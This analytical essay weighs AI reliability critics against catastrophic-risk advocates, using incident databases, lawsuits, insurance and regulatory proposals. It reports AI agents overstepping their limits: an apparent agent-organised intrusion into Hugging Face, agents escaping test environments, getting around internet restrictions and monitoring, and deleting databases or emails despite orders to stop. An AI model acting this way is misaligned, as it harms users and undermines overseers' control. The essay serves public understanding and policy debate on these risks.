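The investigators had only six days to study 1,200 agents, and OpenAI controlled what they could publish, though they said the redactions left out almost nothing important to their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR has since called for independent investigations to trace such behavior back to particular training runs. METR thinks these investigations could take weeks or months. Without one, nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence whether the company's fixes deal with the cause.

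### Unreliability or dangerous competence?

One way to test the two explanations is to ask what would have prevented each incident:

| Change | Replit | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that makes fewer slips | Probably | No, and it might have succeeded sooner |
| A less capable agent | No, since deleting data is easy | Probably |
| Limits on access that hold | Yes | Yes |

The Replit case fits the reliability critics' account well. An error-prone system had more authority than it needed, and its owner was lucky to get his data back. The Hugging Face case looks much more like what the catastrophic-risk advocates predicted, because the agents skillfully pursued a goal nobody had meant them to have. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reads it similarly in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling it "a major warning shot".

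The attack is also a problem for Marcus's older claim that what matters is access, not intelligence. The agents used their own ability to get access to Hugging Face that OpenAI hadn't given them.

Marcus reasonably replies that OpenAI made it too easy for them. He told PBS, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that security companies were laughing at OpenAI for "amateur hour" mistakes. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI, has also said that the industry's internal controls are nowhere near what people expect of a nuclear plant. If they are right, an institution trusted its own security too much, which is a kind of overtrust, although not of the AI itself.

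There is also some evidence that the agents behaved inconsistently. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes an agent that stayed out of the attack after describing another agent's actions as malicious. At least one agent could recognize the problem, while hundreds of others went ahead. A developer can't depend on good judgment that appears in one run and not in the next, although if every agent had behaved the same way, they might all have attacked.

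So both explanations are partly right, but the agents' competence caused most of the damage at Hugging Face. A critic can still call the agents unreliable because OpenAI couldn't rely on them to obey. That meaning is broader than inconsistent success, and it makes unreliability practically the same as the loss of control that the advocates fear. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish the two, warning that an agent can score well on consistency, robustness and calibration "while still pursuing goals misaligned with user intent".

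Marcus was always close to the broader meaning and has moved closer to it. In his 2023 essay on mediocre AI, he wrote that "the real issue is control" and called language models a dress rehearsal for future machines that might be harder to control. In November 2026 he argued that "powerful" was too vague a word, and that the issue was whether people could control the models and whether companies had empowered those models to roam the internet.

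### What people get from agents

People give agents these permissions because the agents are useful. OpenClaw's users have it summarize their inboxes, manage their calendars and check them in for flights, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes the security firm Snyk on developers who build websites from their phones while putting babies to sleep. Snyk sells protection against AI's security flaws, so its enthusiasm is perhaps more convincing than that of a company selling agents.

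The strongest case for AI agents is in programming. In *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*, Lee doubts that today's agents can do original science, but thinks Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, "really is revolutionizing computer programming". Programmers can go back to an earlier version if an agent's work fails a test, while errors are harder to find and undo in most other jobs.

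Lee also points out that a model learns very little once its training ends. A junior employee who deleted a customer's database would remember the mistake, but an agent might repeat it. Its owner therefore has to limit the damage in advance. Scientific American reported that one OpenClaw user planned to give the agent a prepaid card with $100 on it, which would limit losses from bad purchases to $100 however unreliable the agent is. There is no equally simple way to limit the harm from an agent that can read private messages.

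Companies are also offering security services to get more people to use agents. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called OpenClaw "definitely the next ChatGPT", and Nvidia is building free security services for it, according to *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026). Such services could make each agent safer but still increase total harm if they persuade many more businesses to use agents for sensitive work.

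### Marcus's call for a recall

In September 2026, Marcus complained in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that the US government had recalled nothing. On October 10, after the *New York Times* reported an incident involving Anthropic's agents, Marcus (2026) called on the Trump administration to temporarily recall the agents described in his title, *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*. He compared them to a car with defective brakes, which should stay off the road until it is fixed.

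A temporary recall of AI agents could last for years, because nobody yet knows how to make an agent dependable, whereas a carmaker usually knows how to fix faulty brakes. A recall would also be hard to enforce against OpenClaw, which people have already installed on their own machines. AI companies could block it from using their models, but its users could switch to models that anyone can download.

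A more serious problem is that the proposal wouldn't have prevented the incident that did most to inspire it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of OpenAI's internal testing, and a recall covers products already on the market. Marcus could answer that if a company can't contain agents in its own test, customers have little reason to trust the ones it sells. That is a fair argument for caution, but it supports stricter rules for testing at least as strongly as it supports a recall.

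OpenAI's response dealt mostly with internal work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training for its latest models. In September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access, it said it would pause nearly all other work in which its most capable models use tools. The pauses disrupted enough work to suggest that the company took the problem seriously, but OpenAI decided for itself when to end them.

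Marcus repeated his call on November 24, when Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' unreleased models were too powerful to release safely. In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Marcus (2026) acknowledged that some of this might be public relations. He asked the companies to withdraw internet-connected agents voluntarily until they had adequate safety solutions, and wanted the government to intervene if they refused. He also said they should never release a model without internal consensus that it is safe. Taken literally, that would let a single employee block any release, but it would also stop a chief executive from overruling the people who had tested the model.

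## How the warnings compare with recorded incidents

Marcus says nobody should be surprised by the trouble with AI agents. "In fact, I foresaw it," he wrote in September 2026, listing some of his earlier tweets and essays. People tend to remember the warnings that came true, so a fairer test treats warnings as forecasts and includes the ones that failed. That test also needs a good record of what happened, and the existing records are much weaker than their size suggests.

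### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a crowd-sourced collection of media reports about AI mishaps that assigns one number to each event. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Atherton (2025) reported 101 new entries for August to October 2025 in *AI Incident Roundup*. The count rose to 109 for February to April 2026 and 148 for the next three months.

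Atherton, who writes the database's roundups, warns against reading the latest increase in entries as an increase in harm. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because he searched for older local reports there. Without them, the increase over the previous three months would be 22% instead of 36%. Other new entries also describe old events, such as the failure of Google's earthquake alerts in Turkey in February 2023.

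The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a much larger monitor. In mid-November 2026 its total was about 19,011, according to the OECD. This figure combines two things, which OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines separately:

- **An incident** is an event in which AI directly or indirectly leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights.
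- **A hazard** is an event in which AI could plausibly lead to such harm.

Software gathers news stories, and OpenAI's language models classify them by whether they describe an incident or a hazard. The OECD doesn't check whether the stories are true.

The hazard category in the OECD's *AIM* is very broad. Recent entries include Norway's limits on new data centers and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. When Amodei and Altman called for slower AI development in September, *AIM* listed their call as two separate hazards. Warnings about AI therefore raise the hazard count, so a rising count can't show that the warnings were right.

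The total isn't stable either. In mid-September it fell within two days from about 17,629 to about 17,048, the OECD's later figure. The software may have merged or reclassified some entries.

### Why a rising total may not mean rising danger

Like Charlotin's database of court cases, these databases can't give an accident rate, because nobody knows how often people use AI without an incident. For example, if incidents rose 50% in a year while use doubled, each use would be 25% less likely to cause an incident. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that doesn't show AI is getting safer, because journalists may be writing more about other topics, such as AI companies' profits.

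Both databases also depend on press reports, so they can't include incidents that journalists don't know about. The false report about the Chinese ship stayed out of the news for months. OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian government agency that its agents had breached one of the agency's websites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. Near misses are even less likely to reach the news.

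Even when an event is public, people may disagree about whether AI caused it. Amazon's cloud service had a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 after the company's coding agent, Kiro, changed live systems. Amazon blamed user error, while the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) treats the disruption as a malfunction of the AI. Both explanations could be partly right, since someone had to give the agent enough access to cause it.

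### How many incidents involve overtrusted errors?

The reliability critics' argument concerns errors that people trusted, but many recorded incidents involve AI that did exactly what a criminal wanted. The AI Incident Database has published a breakdown of 988 incidents, of which 560 were unintentional, 416 were intentional and 12 were neither or unclear. The largest categories were:

| Main type of risk | Incidents | Share |
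|---|---:|---:|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 12% |
| False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 9% |
| All other types | 238 | 24% |

The first and fourth rows are the closest to AI error, and together they make up 36%. Some cases of discrimination are errors too, such as a wrongful arrest after a false facial recognition match.

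The breakdown has a category for overreliance but doesn't give its count. The five largest of its seven broad groups account for 948 incidents, and overreliance belongs to one of the other two, so it can be the main label for at most 40 incidents, or 4%. That almost certainly underestimates overtrust, because each incident gets only one main label, and a fake citation that a lawyer trusted would probably go under false information.

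The 148 newer entries show a similar pattern. Scams, political influence campaigns and fake sexual images account for 64 of them, or 43%. Groups that consist mostly of errors (false legal and official records, accidents with vehicles and robots, and mistakes by public institutions) account for 45, or 30%. Probably about a third of recorded incidents involve AI error, and overtrust probably played a part in a smaller share, because some errors, such as a delivery robot crashing into a glass bus shelter, happen before anyone can check the AI's decision.

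Deliberate misuse has been growing faster than error. An earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify the same database, attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors but 57% of those from 2025. MIT also found that the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, though the number of these incidents could still have risen. If errors cause 40 of 100 incidents one year and 60 of 300 a few years later, their share halves while their number rises by 50%.

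These counts are good evidence against the view that error is the most common way AI does harm. They are weaker evidence against the view that error is the most dangerous way, because the databases count a deleted set of lecture notes and a fatal missile strike as one incident each. Weighting incidents by severity would help, but experts find severity hard to judge. When two reviewers rated the harm in the same ten incidents for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

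### Tens of thousands of agent incidents

On September 26, 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included escaping test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

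The figure includes failed attempts, as well as incidents from tests in which companies were trying to make their models misbehave. It also reflects how much testing companies do, since they run their models hundreds of thousands of times or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, a rate that would produce 15,000 attempts in a million runs. But Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower.

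Marcus misleadingly called the number of incidents a "toll", a word that usually refers to deaths or injuries. But he was right to ask what happened in the incidents outside the "most". If only 1% of 30,000 incidents did harm, that would still be 300 harmful incidents. Some of the known harm is fairly modest. OpenAI's agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and Fortune (2026) reported that agents had made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks.

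The public record contains only a tiny part of this. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 24 incidents from public documents, 21 of which Anthropic disclosed in reports on its own models. It also includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously. METR included only incidents with enough detail, so the gap between 26 and tens of thousands partly reflects its stricter standard. Such a list also makes companies that publish their models' failures look worse than companies that don't.

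### Six warnings and what happened

All six warnings below are from Marcus, who has made more claims with specific dates than most critics. They are not a random sample, and he chose three of them himself as examples of his foresight, so his success rate here is weak evidence of how accurate his warnings are in general.

| Warning | What happened | Did AI error cause it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
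| Dec. 2022: a first death tied to a chatbot may come in 2023 | A man in Belgium died that year | Possibly | Right, though the cause is uncertain |
| May 2023: outsiders will use AI to affect US elections | Many fakes in 2024, but no clear effect on the result | No | Right about attempts, wrong if it meant disruption |
| May 2023: AI could lead to an accidental war | A near miss in 2026 | Yes, and people trusted it | Not fulfilled |
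| Oct. 2024: more use of language models means more trouble | More recorded incidents | Sometimes | Too vague to score |
| Aug. 2025: people who use coding agents are extremely vulnerable | Deleted files and databases | Often | Mostly right, but not much of a forecast |
| Feb. 2026: OpenClaw is a disaster waiting to happen | Some losses, no known disaster | Sometimes | Partly right |

In a December 2022 article for *Wired*, Marcus wrote that 2023 might well bring "our first death by chatbot", though he added that it would be hard to prove the chatbot was responsible. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had taken his own life after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot, which had reportedly encouraged him.

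This is Marcus's best forecast, because it specified both the event and the year in advance. But more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year worldwide, and as chatbots spread, some of them will have used one shortly beforehand whether or not it influenced them. What the chatbot wrote is therefore much better evidence of its influence than the fact that someone used it. The man's death also isn't a typical case of overtrusted error, because it didn't result from believing a false claim, although a chatbot that encourages suicide has clearly failed.

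Since then, people have blamed chatbots for many more deaths. Atherton's latest roundup groups 11 entries on chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. Most are allegations, and some concern people who consulted ChatGPT while planning an attack, which is misuse.

**The 2024 elections.** Marcus told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that outsiders would use AI systems "to affect our elections". Many others shared this fear. In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, experts ranked misinformation and disinformation, including the AI-generated kind, as the most severe global risk over the next two years.

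People tried to sway the 2024 US election with fakes. In January, voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The AI Incident Database lists a fake CNN graphic with false results from Texas, which someone circulated just before the November election. But there is no good evidence that AI fakes changed the result. Kapoor and Narayanan looked at 78 election deepfakes from around the world and found that about half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

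Romania is the hardest case for this verdict. Its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024 after reports of a covert online campaign, but the main allegations concerned coordinated accounts and paid promotion on TikTok, not AI fakes. Deepfakes may have had a small effect elsewhere, since researchers can't easily measure what changes a person's vote. Any such effect would come from people misusing AI rather than from AI making errors.

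Marcus's Senate warning about accidental war hasn't come true, but it set no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong. The false report about the Chinese ship is the closest AI error is known to have come to causing one, and it makes the warning more credible.

In October 2024 Marcus wrote of large language models (LLMs), "The more people use LLMs, the more trouble we are going to be in." This would be true of almost any technology, even one that was rapidly becoming safer.

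In August 2025 Marcus warned that anyone who uses AI agents to write and install code is "extremely vulnerable, like never before", a danger that had already appeared. He was responding to a man whose cryptocurrency wallet had been drained by a malicious add-on for a coding tool, and Replit's agent had deleted Lemkin's database a month before the warning.

Agents have caused real damage, however. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies, deleted the company's live database and then its backups within seconds, according to *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). In July, an OpenAI agent deleted most of the files in an investor's home folder during a cleanup, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users*. Halamish and Tokarev found that agents caused damage without any attacker in 188 of 7,246 public incidents,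 or 2.6%. Cyera, the security company that published the count, has a commercial interest in making the risk look large.

Marcus's warnings were mostly about attackers exploiting agents, but neither of these deletions involved an attacker. A closer match came in May 2026, when someone reportedly used a Morse code message to make a Grok-linked trading bot hand over $200,000 in cryptocurrency. Together, these cases support the broader claim that people give unreliable agents too much access.

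Marcus called OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen" on February 1, 2026. Three weeks later, it tried to delete Summer Yue's emails despite her commands to stop. This was the kind of error he had described, though losing emails is not a disaster. He had also warned about attackers hijacking people's agents, but in the year's most serious agent incident, the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents organized the intrusion themselves.

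### Events that both sides claim

People who warn of catastrophic risk from AI count some of the same events as evidence for their own view. Soares told the *Guardian* in September 2025 that the suicide of Adam Raine, an American teenager who had confided in ChatGPT, showed the start of a problem that would become catastrophic with smarter AI. He reasoned that OpenAI hadn't intended its chatbot to behave that way and still couldn't prevent it. According to Globaia's *Real-world incident record*, Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

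An event that both sides thought equally likely can't show which side is right. Suppose the critics and the advocates had each put the chance of a serious agent incident in 2026 at 60%. When one happened, an undecided observer would have no new reason to prefer either view. If the critics had said 20%, the same incident would favor the advocates' view three to one. Hardly anyone on either side published such numbers in advance, so both can now say the event supports their view with little risk of contradiction.

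Some of the newer warnings are specific enough to test. According to the OECD, Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could control swarms of agents capable of taking over the entire internet, unless companies put safety measures in place. If nothing like this has happened by September 2027, the forecast will look wrong, though Amodei could still credit the safety measures.

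## Whether markets and liability will hold unreliable AI back

One reply to the reliability critics is that governments don't need new rules for AI, because companies already pay when their products fail. Buyers drop a product that doesn't work, courts make its maker compensate the people it hurt, and insurers charge careless firms more. *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, from Moody's, connects this idea to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. If AI spreads slowly, insurers and courts have time to handle it as they handled earlier inventions. *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, even suggests that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government.

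The argument depends on four conditions:

- Someone notices the error.
- They can trace the harm to the AI system.
- The company responsible can afford to pay.
- The person harmed is able to sue.

A company can lose customers as soon as they notice its errors, but it pays full damages only if all four conditions hold.

### Products that lost their market

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, failed with its buyers. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it, largely on invented patients. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one case, Watson recommended a drug that can cause severe bleeding for a patient who was already bleeding, though this was apparently only a test case. Several hospitals dropped Watson, and in 2022 IBM sold much of its health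 business.

Cancer specialists could see that Watson's advice was poor because they knew what they would have prescribed. The cases that Epic's sepsis tool missed were much harder to notice, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before an outside study exposed the problem in 2021.

General Motors' driverless taxi company, Cruise, also failed, but in large part because of regulators. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report.

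GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the cost and growing competition, so it is unclear how much the crash influenced the decision. But California could act quickly only because it already required permits, a form of pre-deployment approval. Without them, passengers would have depended on Cruise to tell them what had happened.

Buyers of language models react to quality too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's revenue grew by "only" 45% in the third quarter of 2026, and he links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. But customers mostly notice how useful a model is from day to day, so a disastrous error that affects one customer in a million probably has little effect on sales.

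Competition can also make companies less careful. According to thezvi, Anthropic claims in the filing for its stock market listing that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI, and Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. A company that tests a product for six more months may lose customers immediately, while a lawsuit over an untested product can take years.

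### Who pays for a chatbot's false statement

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel, and it refused to pay him. It argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay about C$812.

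PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) concludes from the Moffatt decision that a company is responsible for the information its model gives customers. The principle is sensible, but the decision doesn't bind other courts, and all four conditions were unusually easy to meet. Moffatt had a screenshot, the airline could obviously pay, and the tribunal was set up to handle small claims without lawyers. Someone who never learns that the chatbot was wrong won't sue. If only one misled customer in 50 claims the money back, the company pays for 2% of the harm.

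Google faces a larger claim from Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which is seeking at least $110 million because Google's AI search summaries described a nonexistent lawsuit against it. According to aicentral, the company claims it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as a result. Wolf River could trace the harm because customers canceled contracts after seeing the false summaries, but a job applicant whom an employer rejected without explanation after a similar search would have no way to trace it.

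Companies also use contracts to push responsibility onto users. In its 2024 terms of use, OpenAI told people not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of factual information and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid over the past year, whichever was more. Courts may refuse to enforce such terms when someone has died, and the terms can't bind Wolf River, which is suing over what other people read. But they can discourage users with ordinary losses from suing.

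The harms that lead to lawsuits also differ from the most common errors. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents, while US lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. Authors and publishers can often show that a company copied their books, and many can afford lawyers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books gives AI companies a good reason to be careful about training data but no reason to make their models more accurate.

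### Is a chatbot a product?

The best-known US lawsuits concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to harm themselves or others. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, became the first major test of whether a chatbot is a product or a service. The family normally has to prove carelessness if it is a service, but a product's maker can be liable for a dangerous defect even without that proof.

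In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. According to Moody's, she treated the chatbot app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for those about the ideas it expressed. She also wasn't prepared to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

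Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, which takes the defendants' side, says it left open whether a chatbot is a product. The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's account was true. Her ruling helps other families argue that a chatbot is a product, but no other court has to agree.

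No higher court will review it, because the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. They also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Fortune (2026) reported that they haven't disclosed the terms and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same question about ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. In February 2026 a California court coordinated their case with 11 others against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases in the original coordination request involve deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product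 Liability Cases* (2026). No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI is liable in any of these cases.

OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. A court that accepted this description would not effectively decide the cases, contrary to the view in National Law Review, because the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of negligence. OpenAI has also argued that Raine misused ChatGPT and broke its terms of use.

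A 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It may help AI companies less, because their own models write the text. Social media companies are already losing some lawsuits over how their platforms are designed. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube because the jury had evidence that the platforms' design, and not just their content, had harmed a child, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

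Lawsuits can change products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025, though both changes came only after children had died. Politicians and the Federal Trade Commission were pressing the companies at the same time, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

### Suing over misplaced trust

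Most of these cases aren't about people who believed a false statement, but a lawsuit from July 2026 is much closer to the reliability critics' argument. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor alleges ChatGPT's wrong medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. He will probably have to prove that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without the chatbot, which is hard to do.

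State governments may have an easier task. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it claimed its products were safe when they weren't. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". The states' examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice, and they cite the Hugging Face intrusion. Florida brought a similar case in June.

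This accusation nearly amounts to saying that OpenAI encouraged overtrust. A state can usually sue over misleading advertising without proving that it caused a particular person's injury, so these cases could succeed even if the pastor's fails. The accusations are still unproven, and nine state courts could reach different conclusions.

### What insurers are doing

Insurance could make companies more careful if its price depended on how reliable their AI was, but at present it mostly doesn't. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is in "silent" cover, meaning ordinary policies that neither include nor exclude AI losses, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI found that insurers have largely not priced this risk, according to PYMNTS. The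 underwriting company sells AI insurance, and some people in the industry call such warnings a sales campaign.

Insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for much of the US market, published six optional forms in July 2025 for excluding losses from generative AI, and they took effect in January 2026. Rosanes reports in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that by the end of July, insurers' filings with state regulators had produced 4,078 records of such exclusions, of which 2,369 were in force. The insurer WR Berkley wrote a broader exclusion that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

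These numbers make the retreat look larger than it is. An exclusion in force is one that an insurer may use, so the count doesn't show how many policies contain it. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions right away. In November 2026, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* called the rollout limited and argued that customers should worry more about older exclusions that can also apply to AI.

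An exclusion can make a big company more careful, because it has to pay for its own mistakes. It may not do this for a small one. Suppose a firm worth $1 million uses AI that has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 million of harm. For $20,000 a year, it could remove the risk:

| The firm's insurance | What the risk costs the firm per year | Does it pay to remove the risk? |
|---|---:|---|
| Covers AI at an accurate price | About $50,000 in premiums | Yes |
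| Covers AI silently | Nothing extra | No |
| Excludes AI | $10,000 on average | No |

In the last row, the firm would go bankrupt after losing $1 million, so it has no financial reason to care about the other $4 million, which its victims would never receive. Insurers can therefore restrain AI only if they sell cover priced for AI, and so far there isn't much of it. Munich Re offers up to $50 million in cover for errors by AI models. According to Hindustan Times, specialist insurers often test a customer's AI before covering it, which amounts to an audit.

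The leading AI companies can pay for ordinary lawsuits themselves. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi. But National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that even "the insurance industry in the aggregate" might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers most fear that one flaw in a widely used model will cause thousands of claims at once, much as one flaw could stop every Waymo taxi.

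### What changes in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, while US courts are still arguing about whether it is one. The directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Someone who sues under it has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Free software developed outside any business is exempt.

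The directive makes it easier to trace harm to an AI system. If a person presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the person may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link, and the company can try to disprove it. A maker can also be liable for a harmful update, and it can't use contract terms to escape liability.

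The directive's main limitation is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. A family like the Raines could use it, but it wouldn't have helped people who lost only money, such as Moffatt or someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped some of these people in cases where someone was at fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People can still sue under national law, but they may have to prove how a system they can't inspect went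 wrong.

### Where the pressure reaches

How well markets and liability work varies a lot by sector:

| Use of AI | Do people notice errors? | Can victims get compensation? | Pressure on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | Usually | Yes | Strong, with regulators' help |
| Customer service | Often | Yes, but few bother | Moderate |
| Health advice to the public | Often too late | Unclear | Late |
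| Welfare decisions | Often too late | Sometimes, after years | Late |
| Military targeting | Rarely in public | Almost never | Very weak |

Even visible errors with an obvious culprit don't guarantee results, since court fines haven't stopped lawyers from citing invented cases.

Welfare systems face almost no market pressure, because someone who needs unemployment benefits can't choose another provider. People whom Michigan's MIDAS system had falsely accused of fraud sued the state in 2015. The state argued for years that they couldn't claim damages and agreed to a $20 million settlement only in 2022. By then, many had spent years without money that the state had wrongly taken.

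Liability barely applies to the military. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and the companies that had built the ship's air defense system. A federal appeals court rejected both claims in 1992, because US law protects the government from lawsuits over combat and the court extended that protection to the suppliers. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million in a settlement with Iran, but no court had ordered it to. American service members also generally can't sue their own government over injuries from their service.

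Outside combat, US law can also protect a military supplier if the government approved the design and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This gives AI companies some reason to tell the Pentagon where their models fail. But pressure from buyers can discourage this disclosure, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons showed.

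## What each side would regulate, and where they have campaigned together

Lawsuits usually come too late to help the first victims, so both the reliability critics and the catastrophic-risk advocates want rules that apply earlier. The critics mostly want to regulate particular uses of AI, such as diagnosing patients, while the advocates mostly want to regulate the development of the most powerful models, whatever people use them for.

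| | Reliability critics | Catastrophic-risk advocates |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a rule | Wide release, or use where errors hurt people | The computation used to train a model, or its developer's revenue |
| Who must comply | Makers, and often the institutions that use AI | A handful of large developers |
| What they must show | The system is safe and accurate enough for its purpose | They have a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it |
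| Who enforces it | A new agency or the regulator for that field | In the US so far, state officials |

These are only tendencies, and some people support both kinds of rule.

### Approval before release

In May 2023 Senator John Kennedy asked Marcus to tell a Senate subcommittee what rules he wanted. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, Marcus named three things. The first was a safety review before widespread deployment, like the FDA's review of medicines. If a company releases something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The second was an agency that could monitor AI after release and recall it, and the third was public money for research on safer kinds of AI.

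Marcus's 2024 book, *Taming Silicon Valley*, has a longer list of roughly 11 demands, which Hendrix (2024) interviewed him about in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*. They include transparency about training data, testing of risks and benefits before wide release, and tax incentives for socially useful AI. Marcus thinks the best thing Congress could do is create a single AI agency, because senators are no better placed to judge each new model than they are to judge each new drug, but he didn't expect Congress to do it soon.

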